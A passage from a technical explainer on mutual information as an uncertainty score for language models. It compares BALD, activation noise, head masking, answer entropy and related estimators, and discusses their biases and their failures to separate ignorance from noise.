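Averaging this over the draws turns the term −H(pₛ) into minus the mean entropy. In the other term, pₛ(y) becomes p̄(y), which gives −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y), or H(p̄). The sum of the two terms is the formula for MI.

Because a KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical, MI is zero when all the draws give the same distribution and positive otherwise. Each prediction makes up 1/S of the average, so pₛ(y) is at most S times p̄(y), and MI cannot exceed log S, which is 0.69 nats for two draws and 2.30 for ten. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few draws.

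The two English Civil War prompts show what the subtraction achieves. Suppose there are two noise draws, and only two possible answers:

| Prompt | Probability of "Royalists" in each draw | Total entropy | Mean entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skirmish, draws disagree | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Factions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Skirmish, draws share an error | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

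The total entropy is the same for the factions as for the skirmish with disagreeing draws, so large sets of sampled answers from the two cases would look alike. Mutual information (MI) distinguishes the two cases, but it fails when every draw confidently names the Parliamentarians, who lost. The draws then agree, so MI is zero even though they are wrong. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, epistemic uncertainty shared by all the models ends up in the mean entropy or, as here, in neither term.

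### Probabilities or sampled answers

Liu and colleagues sample one answer under each noise draw and use the entropy of those answers as their score. The answers are samples from the average prediction, so their entropy estimates total uncertainty, not mutual information. The factions prompt would get a high score even if the noise had no effect on the model.

Greedy decoding also yields an MI, but it exaggerates small differences between the altered models. Each model has only one possible answer, so the mean entropy is zero and the entropy of the answers equals the MI between the answer and the noise. If the Royalists' probability on the factions prompt is 0.51 under one draw and 0.49 under another, the greedy answers differ and their entropy is 0.693 nats, while the MI calculated from the probabilities is only 0.0002 nats. Distinguishing small changes around an even split from real disagreement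 therefore requires the probabilities.

Storing the full probabilities takes a lot of memory because a vocabulary can have more than 150,000 tokens. For each mask, Kim and colleagues keep the 64 most probable tokens, combine these lists across masks, and put the remaining probability into a single extra category. On questions with a supplied text, the 64 tokens held over 95% of the probability even at the most uncertain positions. Merging outcomes can only lower MI, so any error from this shortcut makes the score too small.

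Token-level MI also counts disagreements that do not affect the meaning, such as when the most likely token is "sleep" under one mask and "sleeping" under another. Kim and colleagues multiply MI by 1 − A, where A is the average agreement between pairs of masks. To calculate the agreement for a pair, they compare each token in one prediction with each token in the other, and weight the similarity of the two tokens by the product of their probabilities. They compute the similarity from the vectors the model uses to score tokens.

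For predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), A is 0.18 if the two tokens are unrelated, which lowers the score from 0.368 to 0.302. If their similarity is 0.8, A is 0.836 and the score falls to 0.060. The adjusted score is no longer a mutual information, and tokens with similar vectors do not always have similar meanings. For example, two place names could have similar vectors but be different answers.

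### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, set out to choose labels that narrow down the model's parameters θ as quickly as possible. Planning a whole sequence of labels is too hard in general, so they choose one at a time. For an input x, the expected gain is the entropy of the parameters now, minus their average entropy after the label y arrives:

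H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, x, y]

Mutual information is hard to calculate directly because the parameters may have thousands of dimensions or more, and every possible label for every candidate input requires a new posterior. A thousand candidates with ten possible labels each would need ten thousand posteriors.

Houlsby and colleagues' solution is to recognise the expected gain as the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric: the label reveals as much about the parameters, on average, as the parameters reveal about the label. The same number is therefore:

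H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

This version uses only the current posterior and the entropies of predictions. Replacing the averages over θ with averages over S sampled models gives the MI formula.

The two versions match on the skirmish prompt. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and one gives a Royalist win a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The entropy over the two models is 0.693 nats. If a historian reports a Royalist win, Bayes' rule gives the models weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats. A Parliamentarian win reverses the weights, so the entropy is the same. The label is therefore expected to reduce the entropy by 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, which equals the MI computed from the predictions.

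Houlsby and colleagues call this rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), because it picks inputs where plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions. An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, leaves out the mean entropy when applied to classification. It can keep selecting inputs for labeling even when every model assigns near-even probabilities to the possible labels, as with the factions prompt, where another label would not improve the model.

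Houlsby and colleagues applied BALD to Gaussian processes. According to *BALD and BED* (2022), Gal and colleagues later estimated it for neural network classifiers.

### Noise draws in place of the posterior

With activation noise, the formula stays the same but the noise vector ε replaces θ. The result is the mutual information between the next token and ε, which is how much one would learn about ε, on average, from seeing the token. Uncertainty about ε is not a gap in the model's knowledge, because the program draws ε at random and the training data contain no information about it.

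The result is guaranteed to equal BALD only if the noise produces perturbed models in proportion to their posterior probability, and choosing α does not ensure this. Larger noise usually increases MI even though the trained model is unchanged. Large enough noise could make the draws disagree even on the factions prompt, whose answer is settled by the training text. More training data normally narrows the posterior, but it does not narrow the noise, whose width is set by α.

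Kim and colleagues describe their head-mask score as the mutual information (MI) between the mask and the prediction. They interpret it as the model's dependence on particular attention paths, not as posterior uncertainty. MI computed from activation noise needs the same caution, because it measures sensitivity to the chosen noise. Only experiments can show whether that sensitivity is greater where the model lacks knowledge.

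### What BALD itself estimates

MI would be an indirect measure of missing knowledge even if it were computed with samples from the exact posterior. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that BALD, the MI score, can be understood as an estimate of two different unknown quantities. The first, the long-run gain, is how much the entropy of the model's prediction would fall after unlimited new data. The second, the one-label gain, is how much the entropy of the parameters would fall, on average, after one label from the real source.

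Neither is available in advance, because both depend on unobserved data. BALD replaces the real data with data simulated from the model's current predictions. When the model has learned little, the simulated data can differ greatly from the real data.

The two estimates can differ widely. Suppose a model predicting a coin toss has seen no earlier tosses and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. The mean entropy over those probabilities is exactly 0.5 nats, so BALD, the difference between the two entropies, is 0.193 nats.

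Unlimited tosses would lower the entropy of the prediction from 0.693 nats to zero if the coin has heads on both sides, but would not lower it at all if the coin is fair. BALD's 0.193 nats matches neither long-run gain because it is an average over every coin the model considers possible, which makes it a poor guide to the gain for the actual coin. But a single toss lowers the entropy of the parameters by 0.193 nats whichever side lands up, so BALD equals the gain from one label exactly.

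The match is not always this good. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* tests both estimates on simple models that allow exact calculation, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. BALD was closer to the one-label gain than to the long-run gain, and both errors shrank with more data. The paper does not claim this holds in every setting.

The result helps explain why BALD works in active learning. In the paper's experiments, choosing labels by BALD produced better models than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run gain. Active learning adds one label or a small batch at a time, so the benefit of the next label matters more than the effect of unlimited data.

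BALD's success in active learning is therefore weak evidence for using it to measure epistemic uncertainty. Measuring how much of an answer's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge requires estimating the long-run gain, which BALD can do badly.

BALD can also choose poorly when the aim is better predictions, because it doesn't account for which inputs the model will meet in use. It may choose a label that reveals a lot about the parameters but has little bearing on those inputs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and proposes the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a label would reveal about the answers to a stated set of target inputs.

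### Does MI measure ignorance or conflict?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that MI lacks several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, including being highest when the learner knows nothing.

The main example from Wimmer and colleagues compares two states of belief about a yes-or-no question. In the first, every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In the second, the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal plausibility. Wimmer and colleagues regard the even spread as complete ignorance. A learner with the two-point belief knows more, because it has ruled out every probability in between and knows that the answer is fixed. Yet mutual information (MI) is higher for the two-point belief, at 1 bit (0.693 nats) compared with 0.28 bits (0.193 nats) for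 the even spread. Total entropy is 1 bit in both cases because it depends only on the average prediction, which is 0.5 for both.

They conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The even spread includes many hypotheses close to the average of 0.5, whereas both hypotheses in the two-point belief are as far from 0.5 as possible.

The mean entropy is just as unreliable as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. If the draws for the skirmish prompt spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula attributes 0.5 of the 0.693 nats to aleatoric uncertainty, although the winner is on record and so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Wimmer and colleagues observed a similar problem when they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three out of four cases, the mean entropy fell as the training set grew, although the images were no less ambiguous.

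*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and on the penalty for getting it wrong. The expected penalty of the best prediction is the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is −log p(y), and the variance if the task is to predict a number and the penalty is the squared error.

MI can then be interpreted as how much a learner expects to reduce its log loss by finding out the true probabilities before predicting. With the even spread, predicting 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.693 nats, and knowing the true probability would lower this to 0.5 on average, a reduction of 0.193. With the two-point belief, MI is larger because knowing the true probability would remove the full 0.693. Three of Wimmer's co-authors later adopted this interpretation in a paper where MI is one of a family of measures,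 each derived from a different loss function.

This reply justifies the number but does not make it a measure of ignorance in Wimmer and colleagues' sense. It also assumes that the spread of predictions represents the learner's beliefs, which is not true when the spread comes from activation noise.

Wimmer and colleagues object that MI should not change when a range of plausible probabilities moves without changing width, but this objection is weaker than it appears. They report an MI of 0.04 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for an even spread from 0.45 to 0.85. Recalculating gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so MI changes only slightly.

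MI must rise when predictions spread out further around the same average, although Wimmer and colleagues also claim that it can fail to. The total entropy depends only on the average, so it stays the same, while the mean entropy of the predictions falls because entropy is strictly concave. For example, predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 give an MI of 0.082 nats, and predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.368. The example Wimmer and colleagues use does not test this property because its average moves from 0.7 to 0.5.

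Their experiments also show that two reasonable ways of drawing models can give different amounts of total uncertainty and split it differently between mean entropy and MI. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a deep ensemble, both mean entropy and MI rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples models around one trained network, almost all of the increase was in MI, and total uncertainty was about five times as high as the ensemble's.

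### Other measures from the same draws

Once the program has the predictions, it can calculate other measures of spread at almost no extra cost. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive two alternatives to MI by replacing the logarithmic penalty:

- **Summed variance** comes from squared error. For each draw, add up the squared differences between its probabilities and the average ones, then take the mean over draws.
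- **Zero-one spread** comes from counting errors. For each draw, subtract the probability it gives to the average prediction's top answer from the probability of its own top answer, then take the mean over draws.

Two further measures use KL divergences. Mean pairwise KL compares every draw with every other draw instead of with the average. Geometric spread, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer, compares the draws with their normalized geometric mean. Averaging each token's log probabilities across the draws and exponentiating the results gives values that sum to a number Z, which is less than 1 unless all the draws agree. Dividing these values by Z gives the pooled prediction. Geometric spread is the mean KL divergence from this prediction to the draws, which equals −log Z.

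The geometric spread, −log Z, is the part of the draws' average penalty that pooling their predictions removes, whichever token comes next. If two draws give the Royalists probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Z is 0.6. Whoever won, the draws' average penalty is 1.204 nats and the pooled prediction's is 0.693, a difference of 0.511, or −log 0.6.

The measures can rank the same cases differently. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the probabilities that two draws assign to the Royalists. When the average of the two is a tie, the zero-one spread uses the Royalists as the top answer.

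| Draws | MI | Summed variance | Zero-one spread | Mean pairwise KL | Geometric spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.400 | 1.758 | 0.511 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 and 0.9999 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.049 |

MI and geometric spread are almost equal when the predictions are close, as for 0.6 and 0.4. The draws at 0.9 and 0.9999 favor the same winner, but their probabilities of a Parliamentarian victory differ by a factor of a thousand. MI is higher for this pair than for 0.6 and 0.4, while the summed variance is much lower and the zero-one spread is zero. Mean pairwise KL reacts most strongly and, unlike MI, has no upper limit, so one draw that gives a token almost no probability can dominate the result.

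*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) explains why variance reacts so little to unlikely answers. An answer with an average probability of μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which is about 0.01 when μ is 0.01. When the predictions are close together, MI is roughly half the sum over all answers of the variance divided by the average probability. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about rare answers, which matters for language models because most tokens in the vocabulary have very low probabilities at any given position.

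Toure and Stephens also use this sum to identify which answers the models disagree about. They tested it on photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, with a classifier that referred its most uncertain cases to a doctor. Ranking the cases by disagreement about the serious grades of disease, instead of by MI, lowered their measure of missed serious cases by 34.7%. But across all their experiments, how they sampled the models affected the results at least as much as which uncertainty measure they used.

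No measure is best for every purpose. Hofman and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested whether each measure was higher for images from three other datasets than for CIFAR-10 images. They drew the models using ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation. MI had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of dataset and method, but its lead over summed variance was only 0.004 to 0.013. With an ensemble and images from CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.860 for MI, 0.852 for summed variance and 0.762 for zero-one spread.

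Zero-one spread did best in the active learning experiments. It is positive only when some draws give a different top answer from the average prediction, which is when a label is most likely to settle a disagreement about the answer. These results all come from image classifiers with at most a few hundred categories, so they do not show which measure works best for a language model.

Hofman and colleagues argue that total uncertainty, rather than any measure of spread, should determine which answers to withhold. If the predictions reflect the learner's beliefs, ranking by total uncertainty gives the lowest expected error among the answers that remain. When the loss counts errors, total uncertainty is one minus the highest probability in the average prediction. It makes sense to withhold a guess at a die roll because it is likely to be wrong, but MI is zero if all the draws assign one sixth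 to each face. A low AUROC for wrong answers can therefore mean that many errors are aleatoric rather than that MI has failed to detect missing knowledge.

### Token-level MI as a search signal

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) uses MI to guide a search for new solutions to mathematical problems. A language model writes programs that propose solutions, a checker scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the model towards higher scores while the search continues. This kind of training tends to settle on one safe approach, which raises the average score but stops the best score from improving.

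UG-TTT trains five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of Qwen3-8B and keeps the original model fixed. One adapter generates each attempt, and then all five predict every token in it. UG-TTT calculates the mutual information at each token and averages only the highest 7% of values, because most of the code consists of brackets, indentation and other tokens on which the adapters agree. During training, attempts with more disagreement than others in the same group receive a bonus.

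Riaz and colleagues compared UG-TTT with TTT-Discover, which trains a single adapter without the bonus. UG-TTT achieved a better top score on three of four problems, which included packing 26 circles into a square and an overlap problem posed by Paul Erdős. It also kept trying a wider range of algorithms during the search, with an average entropy over algorithm types of about 1.42 bits, compared with 0.65 bits for TTT-Discover. Because UG-TTT both adds the MI bonus and trains five adapters, the comparison does not show how much the bonus contributed.

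In pilot runs, the adapters learned from the same attempts and became nearly identical within two or three rounds of training. The averaged MI fell below 0.001, even though the problems remained unsolved. Riaz and colleagues prevented this with an extra training term that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in their input. The amount of disagreement then depends partly on a setting the researchers chose, as with the size of activation noise.

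## Estimating the spread of whole answers from few samples

Mutual information (MI), as defined so far, compares predictions for a single token, but users need to know how far to trust a whole answer. One method is to generate a single answer and measure how much the altered models disagree at each token. Another is to have each altered model generate its own answer and measure how much the answers differ. The second method requires only the answers' text, but the text is often not enough to determine how much of the variation comes from the noise.

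### Scoring one fixed answer

ASMI, the head-masking method of Kim and colleagues, scores one greedy answer under 40 masks. If MIₜ is the MI at token t and Aₜ is the agreement that discounts near-synonyms, the score for an answer of T tokens is the mean:

U = (1/T) Σₜ MIₜ (1 − Aₜ)

One case comes from BabiQA, a set of questions about short synthetic stories. The model confidently answered "bedroom" to a question about a location when the right answer was "garden". Most masks left the answer unchanged, but a minority switched it to "garden", so the MI at that token was positive.

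The discount for near-synonyms can hide real disagreement when many different wordings are valid. Kim and colleagues therefore also test an adaptive version, which multiplies Aₜ by a factor between 0 and 1. The program samples ten answers, represents each by a hidden state from the middle of the model, and calculates their diversity d as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. The factor is 0.88 at d = 0.1, 0.5 at d = 0.3 and 0.12 at d = 0.5, so the discount shrinks as the answers become more diverse. However, this version needs the ten samples in addition to the greedy answer.

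Scoring a fixed answer takes little compute because the layers below the noise run only once. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the noise starts at layer 21, and there are ten draws. The program runs the first 20 layers once and the other 12 layers ten times, for a total of 20 + 10 × 12 = 140 layer passes instead of 320. If the model generates a new answer for each draw, the texts soon differ, and the lower layers must process each one separately. The model must also generate tokens one at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once when scoring.

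Kim and colleagues timed both approaches on Qwen3-4B. On CoQA, which has long passages, writing an answer and scoring it under 40 masks took a median of 6.35 seconds, compared with 8.73 seconds for semantic entropy with ten sampled answers. On SQuAD, which has shorter passages, the masking method took 2.48 seconds and semantic entropy took 2.16. The median answers were only 4 and 18 tokens long, so these timings do not show how the methods compare on long answers.

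Scoring a fixed answer reveals disagreement only along that answer's path, which matters when the answer includes reasoning. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. One response doubles the 2 bolts instead of halving them and gives a total of 4. Given that response's reasoning, the altered models would probably all predict "4" at the end, because the text leads there. Any disagreement would appear earlier, at the doubling step, so scoring only the final number would miss it.

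### One decisive token among many

Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer also lowers the mean MI per token, because most tokens in a long text are easy to predict. If one token has an MI of 0.368 nats and the others have none, the mean is 0.092 for 4 tokens, 0.020 for 18 tokens and 0.002 for 200 tokens, even though the disagreement about the answer is the same in each case.

There is weak evidence of this dilution on SQuAD. Kim and colleagues tested how well ASMI detects wrong answers after removing the part of the score that the model's ordinary confidence and entropy could predict. The AUROC was 0.550 with the mean over all tokens, 0.594 with the mean of the highest-scoring quarter, and 0.613 with the single highest-scoring token. The evidence is weak because the AUROC for the mean over all tokens is unstable. It fell to 0.501 with a second, independent set of masks.

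Longer answers have more tokens that could score high by chance, so the maximum token score tends to rise with length, as does the sum. Averaging a fixed top percentage of the scores, such as the 7% used in UG-TTT, is a compromise, but that percentage needs tuning on answers of the length expected in use.

### Letting each draw write its own answer

In Liu and colleagues' method, each noise draw writes one response, and the program extracts the final answer from it. For numbers and multiple-choice options, two answers count as the same if their strings match exactly. For free text, the program groups answers with similar vectors from BERT, an older language model. If f(a) is the share of the K responses that give answer a, the answer entropy is:

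H = −Σ f(a) log f(a)

In Liu and colleagues' example, the three answers to the robe question are 3, 3 and 4. Their frequencies are 2/3 and 1/3, so the answer entropy is 0.637 nats. Liu and colleagues report 0.275 because they use base-10 logarithms and round the frequencies. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold chosen for one base does not work for another.

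The score applies to the most common answer, and Liu and colleagues count a question as an error if that answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues instead check the unaltered model's greedy answer. These two answers can differ, so a comparison of the methods should use the same one for both.

Mistakes in grouping distort the entropy. If the grouping program fails to match "Paris" with "The capital is Paris", the entropy is too high, and if it merges two different answers, the entropy is too low. Grouping is harder for code, where two programs can look different but do the same thing. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, search for an input on which two programs behave differently. If the search finds none within ten seconds, they treat the programs as equivalent, so any differences it misses lower the entropy.

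The program can also weight answers by the model's probabilities instead of counting them. Sharma and David do this in one version of their method, but their formula adds up −log p over the groups without multiplying each term by p. For three different programs with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, they report an uncertainty of 7.4, using base-10 logarithms. The entropy of those probabilities is less than 0.005 nats. Their formula gives a high score to a distribution with almost no uncertainty, mainly because two of the programs are very unlikely.

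### Separating the noise from the sampling

Total uncertainty is the mutual information between the noise and the answer plus the mean entropy of the answers within each draw of the noise. The entropy of answers across draws estimates the mutual information under greedy decoding and the total uncertainty at higher temperatures.

The text of a single answer per draw is not enough to divide this total into its parts. Suppose that in a thousand draws, 500 answers name the Royalists and 500 name the Parliamentarians. Half of the altered models might always name the Royalists and the other half always the Parliamentarians, or every model might give either answer with equal probability. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, and more draws with one answer each would not distinguish them.

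Subtracting the answer entropy without noise doesn't work either. Suppose the trained model gives each side a probability of 0.5, while half of the altered models give the Royalists 0.9 and half give them 0.1. The total entropy is 0.693 nats with or without noise, so the subtraction gives zero, but the MI is 0.368 nats. The subtraction fails because each altered model is more certain than the trained one.

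A nested design solves the problem by taking several answers from each draw. The table shows four draws with four answers each, where R stands for Royalists and P for Parliamentarians:

| | Skirmish prompt | Factions prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | R R R R | R R P P |
| Draw 2 | R R R R | R R P P |
| Draw 3 | P P P P | R R P P |
| Draw 4 | P P P P | R R P P |
| Entropy of all 16 answers | 0.693 | 0.693 |
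| Mean entropy within a draw | 0 | 0.693 |
| Estimated MI | 0.693 | 0 |

Both prompts produce eight answers of each kind, so they have the same answer entropy. Only grouping the answers by draw shows that the noise determines the answer on the skirmish prompt and has no effect on the factions prompt.

A program with access to the model's probabilities can manage with fewer answers. For a multiple-choice question, it can read the probability of every option under each noise draw and apply the MI formula directly. For longer answers, it can take one answer from each draw and run all the altered models over it. If yₛ is the answer from draw s, Pₛ(yₛ) is its probability under that draw, and P̄(yₛ) is its average probability over all draws, an estimate of the MI is:

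MI ≈ (1/S) Σₛ log [Pₛ(yₛ) / P̄(yₛ)]

Ten draws require a hundred scoring runs, though the program runs the layers below the noise only once per answer. It must compute the probabilities at the same temperature it used for sampling. The estimate also counts disagreement over wording, because it compares exact strings rather than groups of answers with the same meaning.

### Errors from few draws and few answers

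Estimated MI tends to be too low when there are few draws. When the predictions are close together, MI is roughly half the sum, over answers, of the variance of each answer's probability divided by its average probability. The program measures that variance around the average of the same S draws, which lies closer to them than the true average does. In expectation, the measured variance is therefore (S − 1)/S of the true variance, and estimated MI shrinks by the same factor to leading order.

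Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying MI by S/(S − 1), which is 2 for two draws, 1.11 for ten and 1.03 for forty. They warn that the reasoning assumes members are drawn independently from one distribution, which is generally not true of their ensembles. Activation noise meets this condition because the program draws each ε independently from the same distribution. The correction also assumes that the predictions are close together, which can fail where they disagree most. If every input has the same number of draws, the correction changes the size of the scores but not their ranking.

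No such factor can remove the log S limit on the estimate. Suppose each draw puts all its probability on one answer, and that answer is equally likely to be any of a hundred names. The true MI is log 100, or 4.61 nats. Ten draws cannot give an estimate above 2.30 nats, and the correction raises this only to 2.56. Questions with a hundred possible answers could therefore get nearly the same score as questions with twenty.

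Answer entropy has a similar bias. With n samples, the frequency of an answer with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Entropy is concave, so random variation in the frequencies lowers it on average. For m possible answers, the loss is about:

½ Σ [p(1 − p)/n] / p = (m − 1)/(2n)

For two equally likely answers and ten samples, the average entropy estimate is 0.640 nats, below the true value of 0.693. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2n), where m is the number of distinct answers among the n samples, and brings the average to 0.690. It cannot account for answers that don't appear in the samples. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

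Small samples also produce many tied scores. If only two answers occur, ten samples can give only six values of answer entropy, from 0 when all ten agree to 0.693 when they split evenly. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, all ten samples agree 60% of the time, and the question then gets the same score of zero as one on which the model is certain. This may be one reason why detection on GSM8K improved when Liu and colleagues increased the number of samples from 1 to 20.

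Their confidence intervals account for randomness in sampling answers, but not for how the AUROC would vary with a different set of questions. They collected 40 samples per question, selected K of them 25 times, and measured how much the AUROC changed.

In the nested design, the estimated MI can instead be biased upward. Suppose every draw for the factions prompt chooses evenly at random between two answers, so the true MI is zero. Four answers split two and two only 38% of the time, so the entropy within a draw averages 0.541 nats instead of the true 0.693. The entropy of all 16 answers is closer to the true value, averaging 0.661 nats. The estimated MI therefore averages 0.120 nats, even though the noise has no effect.

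The Miller–Madow correction reduces this false signal to 0.042 nats. Taking more answers per draw also helps, because the error comes mainly from the small groups. Another check is to shuffle the answers between the draws and recalculate the MI. With eight answers of each kind, this gives an average of 0.118 nats, so chance alone would produce an estimate of about that size.

Merging rare tokens into one category, as ASMI does, lowers MI at the token level. Suppose two draws both give the same common word a probability of 0.8 but spread the remaining 0.2 over different sets of rare tokens. The MI is 0.139 nats. If all the rare tokens are merged, the draws have identical distributions and the MI is zero.

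How much this matters depends on the questions. Kim and colleagues found that, for the 10% of tokens with the highest MI on TriviaQA without any documents, the 64 most probable candidates held only 77.3% of the probability, far less than on questions with a passage. Even 256 candidates held 88.5%. Rescoring TriviaQA with 256 candidates slightly worsened the ranking of wrong answers, so the shortcut does not explain ASMI's poor results there.

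### Sums over whole sequences

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, define measures of disagreement for whole sequences of tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of length four, so a program cannot sum over them all. It has to sample sequences and average over the sample. For N sequences with lengths Lₙ, the entropy estimate is:

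H ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ (1/Lₙ) log P̄(yₙ)

Without the division by length, longer answers would generally score higher simply because each further token lowers their probability.

Besides entropy and MI, Malinin and Gales use mean pairwise KL and reverse mutual information. Reverse MI swaps the two distributions in the KL form of MI:

Reverse MI = (1/S) Σₛ KL(P̄‖Pₛ)

If two draws give the Royalists probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information (MI) is 0.368 nats and the reverse MI is 0.511 nats. Their sum, 0.879 nats, is the mean pairwise KL divergence when the average includes each draw paired with itself. Those self-pairs have zero divergence, so leaving them out doubles the mean to 1.758 nats.

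The two directions behave differently when their values are summed over tokens. Suppose an answer generated from these two draws names the winner twice, and the two mentions are independent given the noise. Each mention has an MI of 0.368 nats with the noise, so the sum is 0.736 nats, but the MI between the noise and the whole answer is only 0.514 nats. If the first mention is "Royalists", it probably came from the draw that favours the Royalists, so the second mention adds only 0.146 nats of information about the noise. The token formula still gives both draws equal weight at the second mention, so it counts another 0.368 nats.

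Averaging over more sampled answers does not remove this error, so token-averaged MI does not converge to the MI of the sequence, as Malinin and Gales point out. Token-averaged reverse MI does converge to the reverse MI of the sequence, because its formula weights the draws equally whatever the earlier text was. In the example, the two mentions contribute 0.511 nats each, which sum exactly to the whole answer's reverse MI of 1.022 nats. Unlike MI, reverse MI has no upper limit, so one draw that gives the text almost zero probability can dominate the score.

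This total of 1.022 nats comes from averaging the draws' predictions at each token and multiplying the averages, so the probability of "Royalists" appearing twice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying within each draw first and then averaging gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging at each token has the same effect as redrawing the noise for every token, so methods that rely on a fixed ε should average whole-answer probabilities, which gives a reverse MI of 1.243 nats. This value is also a sum over tokens if the average at each token weights each draw by the probability it gave the earlier text.

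Long answers can have probabilities too small for ordinary double-precision numbers. One of the programs in Sharma and David's example has a log probability of about −850, and the computer stores e⁻⁸⁵⁰ as zero. They avoid this by dividing log probabilities by length, but this also changes the distribution. If two programs of 200 tokens have log probabilities of −443 and −850, the first is e⁴⁰⁷ times as likely as the second, but after the division it is only 7.7 times as likely. Dividing by 200 is equivalent to setting the temperature for whole answers to 200.

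### Mutual information without noise in the model

Some methods use the name mutual information without altering activations or weights. The meaning of the result depends on which variable the method pairs with the answer:

| Method | Variable paired with the answer |
|---|---|
| BALD | The model's parameters |
| Activation noise | The noise vector ε |
| Head masking | The mask |
| Repeated prompting | The model's own earlier answer, placed in the prompt |
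| Variational bounds for in-context learning | The unknown rule behind the examples in the prompt |

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed repeated prompting in 2024, and Sharma and David describe it and adapt it to code. The program first samples several answers to the original question. For each one, it adds the answer to the prompt, repeats the question, and records the probabilities of the new answers. It then groups equivalent answers and calculates how much the new answer depends on the earlier one.

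Suppose the model gives each side 0.5 on the skirmish prompt, but repeats whichever side is already in the prompt with probability 0.9. The pairs Royalists–Royalists and Parliamentarians–Parliamentarians have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed pairs have 0.05 each, so the MI is 0.368 nats. If the model still chooses evenly on the factions prompt after seeing an earlier answer, the MI there is zero. The measure is based on the idea that a model is easier to sway when it lacks knowledge.

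But the MI measures dependence on the earlier answer whatever the cause. A model that tends to copy its prompt would get a high score even for facts it knows. If a model takes the repeated question as a request for another faction and always names the other side, the MI on the factions prompt is 0.693 nats, although the model isn't missing any knowledge. The wording of the second prompt therefore affects the MI.

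Sharma and David's numerical example is an unreliable illustration of the method, because its joint probabilities add up to 1.09 and its MI of 2.18 nats exceeds the maximum for three groups of answers, which is log 3, or 1.10 nats. In their experiment on easy programming problems with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation with the share of tests passed was −0.22 for the MI score and −0.56 for their entropy score. They suggest that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps little here because the problems are unambiguous.

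Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, study prompts that contain labelled examples followed by a new input to label. They treat the model as if it were inferring an unknown rule θ from the examples. Here θ describes the task in the prompt, not the model's weights, so the epistemic uncertainty is what more examples in the prompt could remove. A program cannot sample θ directly. Instead, it makes up an extra input, lets the model answer it, adds both to the prompt, and measures the entropy of the answer to the original question. The average over the possible extra answers U gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty:

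H(y) − E_U H(y | U) ≤ MI(y; θ)

The bound holds because the extra answers are related to y only through the rule, so they contain no more information about y than the rule does. Suppose the examples are coin tosses that leave two rules equally plausible, one where the coin lands heads 90% of the time and one where it lands heads 10% of the time. The entropy of the next toss is 0.693 nats, and its MI with the rule is 0.368. After one made-up toss, the model should give the same side a probability of 0.82 on the next toss, which lowers the entropy to 0.471 nats. The lower bound is then 0.693 − 0.471 = 0.222. Two made-up tosses raise it to 0.285.

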